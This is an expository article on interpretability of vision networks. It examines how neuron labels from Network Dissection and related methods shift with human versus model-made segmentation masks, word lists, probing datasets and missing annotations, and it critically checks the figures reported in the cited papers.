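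Ordinary image annotations miss most of this variety. The photographs in ManyNames came from Visual Genome, an earlier collection in which people had described and named objects. Visual Genome had an average of 7.2 annotations for each of the same 25,315 objects, but only 5% of them had more than one name. Silberer and colleagues suspect that its records often fail to link different descriptions of the same object. For example, separate entries for a single bird include both "bird" and "vulture". In ADE20K, when several names were correct, the one the single annotator chose became the standard for the model.

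### A longer list of names

A finer word list allows more specific labels, but it also lets annotators and models split the same objects among more names. La Rosa and Gilpin computed labels with two versions of ADE20K, one with 150 classes and one with 847. The table shows averages for the highest activation range. The last two columns give the share of each label's mask where the unit is active, which rises when the label covers fewer pixels that the unit doesn't respond to.

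| Source of masks | IoU, 150 classes | IoU, 847 classes | Active share of mask, 150 classes | Active share of mask, 847 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.070 | 0.098 | 0.137 | 0.242 |
| CAT-Seg | 0.079 | 0.103 | 0.139 | 0.236 |
| OpenSeed | 0.064 | 0.079 | 0.110 | 0.152 |
| Closed-vocabulary segmenter | 0.065 | 0.071 | 0.109 | 0.119 |

With human masks, the IoU rose from 0.070 to 0.098. The share of the mask area that was active rose from about 14% to 24%, while the share of the activation that the labels covered rose only from 18.3% to 19.6%. We would expect this if a unit had previously received a broad name that included many objects that did not activate it, and now received a narrower one.

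The comparison needs some caution because the averages for 150 classes cover 512 units, while those for 847 classes cover a random sample of 50. In that sample, the IoU of the human-mask labels averaged 0.098 with a standard deviation of 0.076, which gives a standard error of about 0.011. The rise of 0.028 is about two and a half times that, so it is unlikely to be pure chance, but its size is uncertain. The closed-vocabulary segmenter gives a rough check on the effect of sampling, because it used its own fixed list of names in both experiments and could not have benefited from the longer ADE20K list. Its IoU rose by only 0.006, so the choice of units probably explains a small part of the rise for human masks.

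Naming granularity also doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the longer list includes names for rarer objects that had no mask in the shorter one. Without labels for individual units from both lists, we can't tell how many units went from a broad name to a specific one and how many got a name for something the shorter list lacked. A longer list, like a longer formula, also tends to raise the best score even if the extra words add little information.

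In the lower activation ranges, the human-mask scores barely changed, with IoU in the lowest range going from 0.219 to 0.218. CAT-Seg's score in that range fell from 0.212 to 0.203, and its labels' coverage fell from 32.7% to 30.4%, possibly because CAT-Seg had to divide the same large regions among more names, while the annotator's names for walls, sky and buildings stayed much the same. A longer list can therefore make labels more precise for units that respond to particular objects but less consistent for common regions.

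### How specific sparse-autoencoder features are

The right level of naming also depends on the unit. If a network has one feature for birds in general and another for eagles, no single level suits both. Researchers have begun to measure how broad a feature is by comparing features with biological classification, where the order from broad to narrow is already known.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this with a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, which arranges its features in nested groups. Training requires the smallest group to reconstruct the network's activations as well as it can by itself, which should encourage general features in the early groups and more specific ones later. The images came from iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things labeled by species. The group sizes were 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536, chosen to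 correspond to the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in iNaturalist's classification.

To measure a feature's specificity, the researchers took the 16 images that activated it most. For every pair of images, they found the narrowest biological category that contained both species and recorded its depth: 1 for a kingdom, 2 for a phylum, 3 for a class, 4 for an order and 5 for a family. For example, a sparrow and an eagle are both birds but belong to different orders, so this pair has a depth of 3. The feature's depth was the average over the 120 pairs, and a higher average means a more specific feature.

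| Group of features | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average depth | 3.33 | 2.92 | 3.85 | 3.86 | 4.06 |

Later groups were generally more specific, and the researchers conclude that the autoencoder's hierarchy can align with the human one, but the alignment is loose. The first two groups are in the wrong order, although the first has only three features, so one unusual feature could shift its average considerably. The third and fourth groups have almost the same average. The averages also range only from about the level of a class to that of an order, much less than the five levels the group sizes were meant to match.

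An average depth doesn't identify a unique category. Suppose eight of a feature's images show birds from one order and eight show birds from another, with every bird in a different family. The 56 pairs within an order have a depth of 4 and the 64 pairs across orders have a depth of 3, so the average is 3.47. No biological category lies at that depth, and the average doesn't determine whether the feature's best label is "bird" or a formula joining the two orders.

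Using only the 16 strongest images may make features seem more specific than they are. A feature that activates on all birds might activate most strongly on eagles, so all 16 images could show eagles. The depth would then reflect only the feature's strongest activations and miss its weaker responses to other birds. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) also study hierarchies of this kind.

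People don't name animals by biological rank, although rank is a convenient scale. Eagles belong to one order within the class of birds, so a feature for eagles and their relatives would have a depth of at least 4, while a feature for birds in general would have a depth of about 3. The students in Rosch and colleagues' study knew the word "eagle" but almost always wrote "bird" under pictures of eagles. If people describe features the same way, they may label both features "bird".

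## Concepts missing from the word list or from the annotations

Sometimes no available label is true of a unit, not even a vague one like "bird" for a unit that responds to eagles. The algorithm then returns whichever wrong concept overlaps most with the unit's activations. Because people and models draw different masks, the human-mask and model-mask labels can be different wrong concepts. Choosing more general or more specific names doesn't reconcile them, since neither concept is what the unit detects.

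La Rosa and Gilpin found a channel in their scene classifier that appeared to respond to shops or shop windows. ADE20K's word list contains neither, and both human and model masks led to related concepts such as "trade name". With model masks, that label had an IoU of 0.093, more than twice the usual 0.04 cut-off, so a reader could not tell from the score that the list lacked a closer word. For another unit, human and model masks led to different concepts and different photographs, but the photographs shared a visual pattern that the list had no word for.

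### Missing words, annotations and photographs

The right label can be unavailable for several reasons, and they affect human and model masks differently. The table shows these reasons for a unit that responds to kettles.

| What is missing | With human masks | With model masks |
|---|---|---|
| The word "kettle" in the list | Kettles have no mask | Kettles have no mask of their own, and the model may give their pixels another name |
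| The annotators' outlines of kettles | "Kettle" scores low or has no mask | The model may still find the kettles, so "kettle" can win |
| Photographs of kettles | The label names something else that activates the unit | The label names something else that activates the unit |

If the probing dataset has no kettles, a unit that detects kettles still gets a label, because Network Dissection's threshold always keeps the top 0.5% of its activations. In a dataset of street scenes, the unit's strongest activations might fall on fire hydrants. Human and model masks could then both produce the label "fire hydrant", so their agreement isn't evidence that the dataset contains what the unit learned to detect.

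### When a segmenter must name every pixel

Most of the segmentation models that La Rosa and Gilpin tested must give every pixel a name from the list, so they give an unsuitable name to any object that the list doesn't cover. This creates a false mask, which becomes another candidate for a unit's label.

Suppose the photographs show 60 kettles and 40 vases, all the same size, and one unit activates on exactly the kettles. The word list contains "vase" and "counter" but not "kettle", so the annotators ignore the kettles and draw the counter masks over them. If the kettles take up 5% of the counters' area, the unit has an IoU of 0.05 with "counter", which becomes its human-mask label. The segmentation model labels every kettle as a vase, so its "vase" mask covers all 100 objects. The unit has an IoU of 0.6 with that mask, although it doesn't activate on vases.

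The error also affects units whose correct word is in the list. A unit that responds only to vases has an IoU of 1 with the annotators' mask for "vase", but only 0.4 with the model's. La Rosa and Gilpin warn of this kind of cascade. They call the false masks hallucinations and report that vertical tanks were often mistaken for arcade machines. Such an error is easy to see in the photographs but can't be detected from the label alone.

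La Rosa and Gilpin's results for Pascal VOC, a dataset that names only 20 kinds of object, look like the effect of forced assignment. On 50 units of the scene classifier, human-mask labels had an average IoU of 0.077 in the lowest activation range, while the five open-vocabulary segmenters scored between 0.189 and 0.276. In the highest range, the human-mask labels still scored 0.077, but the segmenters scored only 0.051 to 0.058. We would expect this if the segmenters had to give walls, trees and roads one of the 20 names. Their masks would then be larger, so they would cover more of the diffuse activations in the lowest range but fit the concentrated activations in the highest range less well. The closed-vocabulary segmenter, which kept its own longer list of names, scored 0.084 in the highest range. La Rosa and Gilpin regard the results as comparable across models and datasets, and they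 didn't test this explanation.

Adding catch-all words such as "background" and "other" to the list partly solves the problem. The model can assign unlisted objects to these words, and the program leaves their masks out of the search for labels. If "other" takes 45 of the 60 kettles in the example, the vase unit's IoU with "vase" rises from 0.4 to 40/55 = 0.73. The kettle unit's falls from 0.6 to 15/100 = 0.15, but "vase" can still become the kettle unit's label.

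How well the catch-all words work depends on the segmentation model, particularly whether it was trained with a background class. They can also cover too much, as MasQCLIP's "background" class did when it included the large common regions in ADE20K.

Listing every word in the language isn't practical either, because the model computes a score for each word at each pixel before it chooses the highest. With 10,000 words and a 640 by 640 pixel image, that is about 4.1 billion scores, or 16 gigabytes at four bytes each.

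Adding a missing word to the list after inspecting a unit helps only if the segmenter can recognise what the word refers to, and it can't always do so. Open-vocabulary segmenters usually insert each word into a fixed phrase, such as "a photo of a", before they compute its embedding. This works for a tree, but it produces unnatural phrases for patterns and other abstract concepts. When La Rosa and Gilpin tried phrases better suited to labelling neurons, the masks got worse, probably because the models had been trained with the original phrases.

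### A bird classifier probed with the wrong words

La Rosa and Gilpin tested a case in which the usual word lists were clearly unsuitable. They labeled the 2,048 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet50 that identifies bird species. Its training photographs came from CUB, a collection covering 200 species, for which they had no suitable human masks. They compared three ways of labelling the units:

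- They probed the network with ADE20K's photographs of scenes and used the human masks.
- They probed it with CUB's photographs and used the closed-vocabulary segmenter, which has "bird" in its fixed list but no species.
- They probed it with CUB's photographs and used CAT-Seg with an open word list.

The open list was based on the categories in CUB's annotations, with separate subsets for species, colours, shapes, parts, coloured parts, shapes of parts and patterns on parts, such as "solid bird's breast". An eighth subset contained ADE20K's words, so that units responding to water or other surroundings could also get a label. Each subset included "background" and "other".

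Let $A$ be the unit's active pixels in a given activation range and $L$ the pixels in the label's mask, both counted over the whole dataset. Besides IoU, they measured activation coverage, the share of $A$ that lies in $L$, and detection accuracy, the share of $L$ that lies in $A$.

$$\text{activation coverage}=\frac{|A\cap L|}{|A|}\qquad\text{detection accuracy}=\frac{|A\cap L|}{|L|}$$

A label that is too broad tends to have high coverage and low detection accuracy. A label's IoU can't exceed the lower of the two.

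| Highest activation range | IoU | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human masks, ADE20K photographs | 0.052 | 0.144 | 0.100 |
| Closed-vocabulary segmenter, CUB photographs | 0.029 | 0.674 | 0.033 |
| CAT-Seg with the open list, CUB photographs | 0.077 | 0.188 | 0.131 |

With ADE20K, some labels named things unrelated to birds, such as "pool table" (IoU 0.328) and "car" (IoU 0.22). La Rosa and Gilpin describe these labels as hallucinations of the bird classifier. The units did activate on pool tables and cars, so the labels may be accurate for ADE20K, but that doesn't show that they also describe what the units do with photographs of birds. Even a high IoU doesn't show this, since the score for "pool table" is more than four times the average for the open list.

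The closed-vocabulary segmenter included "bird" in its labels for many units. On average, 67% of the activation fell inside the label's mask, but the units were active on only 3.3% of the mask. "Bird" is a true label, so this failure is closer to a difference in how specific the names are. But the segmenter's word list is fixed, so users can't add species or parts.

In the lowest activation range, the closed-vocabulary segmenter had a higher IoU (0.388) than the open list (0.357). Its vocabulary includes water, sky and other broad regions that fit those activations well. A missing word matters most for units and activation ranges that respond to something specific.

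The open list scored best in the highest range, but La Rosa and Gilpin wrote it for this task, refined it after looking at the results, and made it much more detailed than the fixed list. CAT-Seg may also draw better masks than the closed-vocabulary segmenter. OpenSeed gives a fairer comparison because it uses the same underlying image network as the closed-vocabulary segmenter. With the open list, OpenSeed's IoU was 0.042 and its detection accuracy was 0.060, compared with 0.029 and 0.033 for the closed-vocabulary segmenter. The better words therefore probably account for part of the improvement.

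The averages of 0.052 and 0.077 come from different photographs, so we can't interpret the gap between them in the same way. The 0.052 average could be lower because ADE20K doesn't contain what the units detect, even if its human masks are excellent.

### The same units with two probing datasets

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, had already measured how much labels depend on the probing dataset. At the time, researchers had few annotated datasets to choose from, and most used Broden. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran Network Dissection twice on a ResNet18 that classifies scenes, once with Broden's ADE20K images and once with its Pascal images. They then compared the two labels of each of the 123 units that passed the 0.04 cut-off in both runs.

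| Unit | Label with ADE20K | Label with Pascal | IoU with ADE20K | IoU with Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | potted plant | 0.082 | 0.194 |
| 386 | autobus | bus | 0.067 | 0.200 |
| 435 | runway | airplane | 0.071 | 0.189 |
| 185 | chair | horse | 0.077 | 0.153 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | tv | 0.193 | 0.086 |

They classed the first three pairs in the table as the same or similar concepts and the other three as very different. They put 60 of the 123 units in the "very different" group in the main text, but 69 in the appendix. Either way, about half the labels changed substantially although the network and the algorithm stayed the same. A stricter reader would count more, since a runway and an airplane are different things that appear in the same photographs.

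"Pool table" was a common substitute here too, assigned to seven of the 123 units with ADE20K. With Pascal, the same seven units were labeled "airplane", "ceiling", "horse", "food", "bird", "motorbike" and "tv". Five of the seven "pool table" labels had an IoU below 0.07, so most of them were weak.

Such changes could also occur because a unit responds to several unrelated things. If a unit activates on both chairs and horses, one dataset might reveal its response to chairs and the other its response to horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that only seven of the 69 units in their appendix passed the cut-off for both labels, and concluded that units with several meanings were not the main cause.

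That check could miss units with several meanings if one of the concepts is rare. Suppose horses appear in 0.2% of a dataset's images and fill a tenth of each of those images, so they cover 0.02% of all pixels. A unit active on 0.5% of the pixels then has an IoU with "horse" of at most 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, so it would not pass the cut-off even if it activated on every horse.

How often a concept appears differs greatly between the two datasets. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20K images. This kind of difference may explain the label for unit 257. ADE20K has a word for buses, since unit 386 was labeled "autobus", but unit 257 was labeled "tent" with a score that barely passed. Buses may have covered too few pixels in ADE20K for "autobus" to score highest.

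The photographs also show the same kinds of place differently. Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, whereas ADE20K's show the whole room. Because the images, word lists and annotations all changed together, the experiment doesn't show how many labels changed because of each one.

Even when a concept was in both word lists, the result could depend on the dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested TCAV, which represents a concept as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. They computed this direction separately with each dataset for 32 reasonably common concepts. The two directions for each concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means identical and values near 0 mean unrelated. Even so, the directions predicted fairly well whether the concept was present in an image.

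In one study, researchers measured how closely a probing dataset matches a network's training data by resetting the network's final layer and retraining it on the probing images to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained scene classifier matched the original on 75.7% of ADE20K images but only 63.7% of Pascal images. For a bird classifier probed with CUB's own test images, the match was 89.3%. The researchers recommend probing a network with images like those it was trained on.

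In 2022 that advice was hard to follow, because few such collections had concept labels. Open-vocabulary segmentation makes it easier. La Rosa and Gilpin could probe the bird classifier with photographs of birds because CAT-Seg made the masks, though they still had to supply the right words.

### Objects that annotators left out

Even with suitable photographs and a very large vocabulary, a label can be wrong because nobody annotated the relevant object. This can happen with concept induction, a method that uses logical reasoning to find a label. In *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues applied it to a network that sorts ADE20K photographs into ten types of scene. They labeled the 64 neurons of a late layer, each of which returns one number per image.

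1. Show the network 1,370 ADE20K images and find each unit's maximum activation.
2. Collect the images that reach at least 80% of the maximum as positive examples, and those that reach at most 20% as negative examples.
3. List the objects that annotators named in each image, ignoring their outlines, and match the names to a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia.
4. Search the hierarchy for a class, or a combination of classes, that applies to the positive examples and not to the negative ones.

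For unit 1, the result was "cross walk". The hierarchy contains far more words than any list used with masks, but the search can use only what the annotators recorded. If they overlooked the kettles in the positive examples, having "kettle" among the two million classes does not help. Dalal and colleagues also tried replacing the logical search with GPT-4, a large language model, but it received the same lists of annotated objects, so it had no direct evidence of the missing ones either.

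The score used to rank candidate labels can be high even for a poor label. It is the share of examples that the label sorts correctly, by applying to positive examples and not to negative ones. With 10 positive and 990 negative examples, a label that applies to no image scores 0.99. All 50 labels that Dalal and colleagues report scored at least 0.96, including "paper towels, jar" at 0.999. Yet when they tested that label on new pictures of paper towels and jars from Google Images, none activated the unit strongly. They regard the labels of 20 units as confirmed.

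A confirmed label can still be unreliable, because the unit may also respond to many other things. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, found that the "building" unit activated at least slightly on 89% of pictures of buildings, but also on 72% of pictures without any. They therefore gave each label an error margin, which is the share of images without the concept that still activate the unit above a chosen level:

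$$\text{error margin}=\frac{\text{images without the concept that activate the unit}}{\text{all images without the concept}}$$

For unit 62, labeled "buffet", 12.374% of pictures without a buffet activated the unit above 20% of its maximum activation. Raising the threshold to 40% reduced this margin to 3.7%.

The paper also states that at most about 12.374% of buffet detections would be wrong. That doesn't follow, because the margin doesn't account for how rare buffets are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 photographs show a buffet and the unit activates on all 10. It also activates on about 123 of the other 990, so 123 of its 133 activations, or about 92%, are wrong.

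Requiring several units to activate together can reduce the margin. At the 20% threshold, one of the "skyscraper" units had a margin of 21.9%. When Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler required four units associated with skyscrapers to activate at once, the margin fell to 0.9%. But this requirement also missed more skyscrapers. At the lowest threshold, where any activation counts, the single unit responded to 99% of skyscraper pictures and the group of four to 81%.

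They had computed these margins with pictures from Google Images and wanted to check them on ADE20K. The missing annotations were a problem because the check needs images that really have no buffet. Suppose 1,000 images have no annotation for "buffet", but 50 of them show one. If the unit activates on those 50 and on 95 of the other 950, the apparent margin is 145/1,000 = 14.5%, because the 50 correct responses count as errors. The true margin is 95/950 = 10%.

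Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler judged ADE20K's annotations too incomplete for this purpose, even though they are unusually rich. They had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers add missing labels to 1,050 randomly chosen images, using a list of the concepts under test. With the expanded annotations, 25.8% of the ADE20K images without a buffet activated the "buffet" unit above the 20% threshold, more than double the figure for Google Images. The workers may have missed some buffets, but it seems at least as likely that the photographs differed, since ADE20K contains many kitchens and dining rooms, which may resemble a buffet more than the Google pictures did.

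Like "buffet", "cross walk" exceeded its margin, with the figure at the same threshold rising from 6.8% to 16.4%. For the two "building" units together, it fell from 12.3% to 5.2%. Across 33 labels or groups of units and four thresholds, 72 of the 132 tests supported the prediction that ADE20K would produce fewer false activations than Google Images. Dalal and colleagues then tested only the successful cases and obtained a p-value below one in a million. Because they had already removed the cases that failed, that result provides little evidence of how well error margins carry over to a new dataset.

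## How often human and model masks give different labels

Uneven outlines, competing names and missing words can each change a unit's label. La Rosa and Gilpin labeled the same units twice, once using masks drawn by people and once using masks drawn by a model, to find out how often the label changed.

The units were the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on Places365, a large collection of photographs sorted by type of place. Both rounds of labeling used ADE20K's validation images, its 150 class names, and the same search for formulas of up to three concepts. The search covered five activation ranges per unit, which gives one pair of labels for each unit in each range, or 2,560 pairs. One round used the masks that ADE20K's annotator drew, and the other used masks that CAT-Seg made from the photographs and class names.

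Every pixel has only one name in both rounds, so AND always gives an empty mask, AND NOT removes nothing, and each label amounts to a union of up to three concepts. The lack of overlap also makes an incomplete search an unlikely cause of the differences, because the suboptimal labels that La Rosa and Gilpin found in their work on beam search came from data with overlapping concepts.

### Similar scores, different concepts

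The table gives the average IoU of the labels from each round and the share of label concepts that the two rounds had in common.

| Activation range | IoU, human masks | IoU, CAT-Seg masks | Concepts in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.219 | 0.212 | 86% |
| Second | 0.132 | 0.130 | 91% |
| Third | 0.102 | 0.105 | 82% |
| Fourth | 0.083 | 0.090 | 70% |
| Highest | 0.070 | 0.079 | 56% |

The scores come from the paper's appendix. The main text almost certainly contains a copying error, since all three of its CAT-Seg scores for the third range are identical to those for the second. One of them is an IoU of 0.130, which would be more than a quarter higher than the human masks' IoU in the third range.

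The average scores never differ by more than 0.009. With 512 units, a gap of that size in the highest range is probably not due to chance, but it is small, and La Rosa and Gilpin conclude that replacing human masks with model masks causes no significant loss of quality. In the same range, however, 44% of the concepts are not shared. The two sets of masks would therefore often give different answers about what a particular unit detects, despite their similar average scores.

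### How two labels can score the same

Labels in the highest range describe only a small part of what activates a unit. On average, the human-mask label covers 18.3% of the unit's active pixels and the model-mask label covers 21.4%. Because each label covers only about a fifth of the active pixels, the two could cover entirely different ones.

Counting whole photographs gives a similar result. Of the photographs in which a unit's activation reaches the highest range, only 28.5% have any active pixels inside the human-mask label and 31.1% inside the model-mask label. In the lowest range, the figures are 87.3% and 85.5%. A label in the highest range misses most of the photographs, so another label can do equally well on different ones.

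Human and model masks can also give different labels when the masks differ only slightly. Suppose a unit has 1,000 active pixels, and the first two concepts in its label cover 300 of them along with 2,000 inactive pixels. The third concept could be "sofa" or "bed", either of which would add 700 inactive pixels. With the annotator's masks, "sofa" adds 100 active pixels and "bed" adds 90, so the formula with "sofa" has an IoU of 400/3,700 = 0.108 and the one with "bed" has 390/3,700 = 0.105. If CAT-Seg outlines the beds slightly better and the sofas slightly worse, the two scores swap. The best IoU is still 0.108, but the third concept in the label changes from "sofa" to "bed".

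Near-ties like this are common in real units. La Rosa and Gilpin compared the labels found by beam search with the best possible labels, using the same human masks from Broden for both. The table shows how often the two labels differed, how many of the differing pairs contained different concepts (the rest combined the same concepts in another way), and the average IoU of the differing pairs.

| Network | Units with different labels | Of these, different concepts | IoU, beam search | IoU, best label |
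|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 9% | 76% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 93% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet161 | 39% | 73% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The concepts changed in about 7% of the ResNet18 units, 21% of the AlexNet units and 28% of the DenseNet161 units. The masks stayed the same, and IoU differed by an average of 0.004 or less. If an alternative label is often this close to the best one, we should expect even new masks as good as the old ones to change many labels.

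La Rosa and Gilpin scored each label only on the masks it came from. Scoring the human-mask labels on CAT-Seg's masks, and vice versa, would distinguish near-ties from serious disagreements. If "sofa" scored 0.105 on the masks that produced the label "bed", the two labels would be nearly tied. If it scored 0.02, the two sets of masks would differ greatly in where they mark sofas.

### Agreement about default labels

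Most labels in the lower ranges are default ones, so the high agreement there is only weak evidence that human and model masks identify the same thing as what the unit detects.

La Rosa and Gilpin found that in the lowest range the two labels differed by only one concept, with "building" in the human-mask label where the model-mask label had "person". The same default label recurs across units, so one such swap can appear hundreds of times. This may be why agreement is slightly lower in the lowest range than in the second, although the lowest range should be the least informative about the unit.

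### Shared concepts and identical labels

The 56% is the overlap in concepts, but readers may take it as the share of units with the same label. La Rosa and Gilpin describe it as an overlap in concepts and then conclude that almost half of the explanations differ, although the share of explanations that differ is a separate quantity.

If every label has three concepts, an overlap of 56% means that anywhere from zero to 56% of the units have identical labels. The share is 56% if the remaining units have no concepts in common, and zero if 68% of the units share two concepts and the other 32% share one. In the lowest range, if each differing label has only one concept swapped, an overlap of 86% means that about 42% of the units have a different label.

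The counting method could also miss some differences. La Rosa and Gilpin looked for concepts that were in the human-mask label but missing from the model-mask label. If the human-mask label were "bed" and the model-mask label were "bed OR lamp OR sofa", nothing would be missing, although the second label is much broader. Such cases are probably rare, because longer formulas usually score higher, so most labels should contain the maximum of three concepts.

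They also ignored concepts that follow AND NOT, because different choices of that concept often give the same overlap with the unit. This is reasonable in this experiment because, when no two masks overlap, "bed AND NOT car" and "bed AND NOT river" select the same pixels as "bed", so we learn nothing about the unit from the negated concept.

When masks overlap, the negated words can matter, though some still have no effect. La Rosa and Gilpin give the example of a unit that beam search labeled "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". A reader might conclude that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset contains none, so it doesn't support that conclusion. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same score but applies the exclusion only to flowers, which do appear in dining rooms. Anyone who repeated the comparison of human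 and model masks on a dataset such as Broden would need to compare the whole formula.

### What the differing labels look like

La Rosa and Gilpin examined some disagreements in the highest range and found several causes. If the annotator and CAT-Seg drew the same outlines for the devices that one called "cdplayer" and the other "videoplayer", the unit would get the same IoU from either word, but the comparison would still count a concept that the labels don't share.

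Mislabeling tanks as arcade machines, as CAT-Seg did, could produce equally similar scores. Suppose a unit activates on vertical tanks, and CAT-Seg labels every one of them as an arcade machine. If the photographs contain few real arcade machines, the unit's IoU with "arcade machine" is almost the same as its IoU with a correct mask for "tank". But a reader would wrongly expect the unit to activate on pictures of an amusement arcade. La Rosa and Gilpin say that subtler cases, in which the annotations or the word list differ in granularity, are more frequent than such errors.

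When the word list has no word for a visual pattern, as in another of their examples, human and model masks can lead to different labels with different photographs. For example, a unit might respond to rows of parallel slats, which occur on window blinds, radiators and benches. Its activations might overlap slightly more with "blind" than "radiator" when measured with human masks, but the order might reverse with model masks. A researcher who checked each label against its own photographs would see the unit respond to slats in both sets and might accept both labels, even though each names only one kind of object with slats and the unit would also activate on a bench.

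The scores would look ordinary in all these cases, so someone has to look at the pixels to tell a harmless change of name from a wrong name or a missing word.

### How much of the difference is granularity

La Rosa and Gilpin then tried to measure how many of the differences came from granularity. They first merged differing concepts under a shared broader term, or hypernym, if WordNet, a database of English words and their relations, had a suitable one. They then sorted the remaining pairs by how often the two concepts occur together in the photographs that activate the unit's label.

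| Relation between the differing concepts | Share of all concepts |
|---|---|
| WordNet has a suitable hypernym for both | 4% |
| They occur together in more than 75% of the photographs | 8% |
| They occur together in more than 50% | 17% |
| They seldom or never occur together | 19% |

They attribute the first two rows, 12% of the concepts, to granularity. They explain the other 36% mainly by the limits of the word list, as with the pattern that had no name.

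The four rows add up to 48%, but an overlap of 56% leaves only 44% to explain. Rounding could account for at most 2.5 of the 4 extra points. An earlier draft of the paper, La Rosa and Gilpin's *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, gives the same numbers, and neither version reconciles them. The breakdown evidently refers to the highest range, since the average share of differing concepts over all five ranges is only 23%. One possible reason for the extra 4 points is that La Rosa and Gilpin made new masks each time they merged words, so the rows may not all come from the same set of labels.

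The gap hardly affects the main result, because granularity accounts for 12 points, about a quarter of the differences, whether the total is 48 or 44. La Rosa and Gilpin give granularity more prominence than that when they discuss examples, but they write in an appendix that differences in granularity affect only a small subset of the explanations.

The explanation for the remaining three quarters is less certain. A missing word is one reason for two unrelated labels, but a pair could also end up in the last row because of a segmentation error, such as the one with the arcade machines, or a near-tie between two concepts that each fit part of what the unit responds to. We can't tell which of these happened from how often "sofa" and "bed" appear in the same photograph.

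### Why co-occurrence is a weak sign of granularity

Two concepts can occur in the same photograph without being more and less detailed descriptions of the same thing. La Rosa and Gilpin report that "mountain" and "hill" occur together in more than 75% of the relevant photographs, and these words could well describe the same slope. But their other example is "traffic light" and "road", where neither is a more general term for the other or a part of it.

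Suppose a unit responds to traffic lights, but CAT-Seg misses most of them because they are small. The model-mask label might then be "road". Nearly every photograph with a traffic light also shows a road, so the pair would count as a difference in granularity, even though the labels differ because CAT-Seg missed the traffic lights. Common concepts such as walls, floors and sky would cause the same problem more widely, because they appear with almost everything in their kind of scene. The 8% may therefore include many pairs whose labels differ for reasons other than granularity.

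The opposite error is also possible, depending on whose masks La Rosa and Gilpin used for the count, which they don't specify. If each photograph shows only one drinking vessel, "mug" and "cup" never occur together in the annotator's masks. A human-mask label "mug" and a model-mask label "cup" would then fall into the last row of the table, even though they differ only in wording. Counting how often the annotator's "mug" occurs with CAT-Seg's "cup" would give a very different result.

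The 4% from WordNet is more likely to be too low than too high. WordNet had no usable hypernym for "cushion" and "pillow", for example, so La Rosa and Gilpin couldn't merge them.

Comparing the masks directly would be more informative. For a unit labeled "mug" in one round and "cup" in the other, we could measure how much the annotator's mask for "mug" overlaps CAT-Seg's mask for "cup" on the unit's active photographs. If the masks nearly coincide, the labels are different names for the same region. If one mask lies inside the other, as a wheel lies inside a car, the difference is in segmentation. If they barely overlap, the labels refer to different things, so "traffic light" would no longer be classified as a finer version of "road".

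### One network and one dataset

La Rosa and Gilpin repeated the comparison of scores on other networks and datasets, but they report the overlap in concepts only for the ResNet18 with ADE20K and CAT-Seg. The table gives the average IoU in the highest range for some of the other settings, each with 50 randomly chosen units. All three networks classify places.

| Network | Probing dataset | IoU, human masks | IoU, CAT-Seg masks |
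|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | ADE20K | 0.103 | 0.108 |
| AlexNet | ADE20K | 0.055 | 0.059 |
| ResNet18 | COCO-Stuff | 0.078 | 0.080 |
| ResNet18 | Pascal-Context | 0.077 | 0.079 |
| ResNet18 | Mapillary Vistas | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| ResNet18 | Cityscapes | 0.050 | 0.045 |

None of these differences is larger than we would expect by chance from 50 units. The scores therefore seem to be similar fairly widely, except on Pascal VOC, which has 20 names. We can't infer that the labels overlap by 56% elsewhere, because the scores in the original experiment were similar even though the labels were very different.

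The overlap could easily be higher or lower with another dataset or network. The version of Cityscapes that La Rosa and Gilpin used to test their search has only 25 concepts, so there are fewer candidates for each label and agreement might be higher. Agreement might be lower on ADE20K, where 847 classes give the annotator and CAT-Seg more names to choose from for the same object. In the search comparison on Broden, concepts changed for four times as many units in DenseNet161 as in ResNet18, which suggests that near-ties are more common in some networks than in others. Other segmentation models gave comparable scores on the ResNet18, but La Rosa and Gilpin don't report how many concepts those models' labels shared with the human-mask labels or with CAT-Seg's.

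About half of the labels changed substantially when Ramaswamy and colleagues replaced one human-annotated probing dataset with another. This rate is not directly comparable with La Rosa and Gilpin's, because Ramaswamy and colleagues counted units with one-word labels, whereas La Rosa and Gilpin counted concepts in longer formulas. Still, a large share of the labels can change even when humans annotated both datasets.

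The most useful comparison would keep the photographs and the word list fixed and use masks from two different people. La Rosa and Gilpin's experiment has no such control, so we don't know how much of the 44% is specific to a segmentation model. It could be much less than all of it, because the two outside annotators who relabeled some of ADE20K's images disagreed with the original annotator on more than half of the pixels. Masks from either of them might have changed as many unit labels as CAT-Seg's did.

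## Methods for bringing labels into line

Researchers can often make a neuron's label from human-drawn masks match its label from model-generated masks by changing the list of candidate words. But the new list applies to every neuron in the network, so a change that resolves one disagreement can make another neuron's label less accurate. A higher rate of agreement therefore doesn't by itself show that the labels have improved.

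### Merging synonyms when building a dataset

Bau and colleagues had to reconcile names before they could label any units, because the five datasets they combined into Broden used different words for the same things. They followed these rules:

- Every class gets an English word as its name.
- Labels that share a synonym become one label.
- Words for position, such as "left" and "top", don't count.
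- 29 overly general synonyms, such as "machine" for "car", don't count either.
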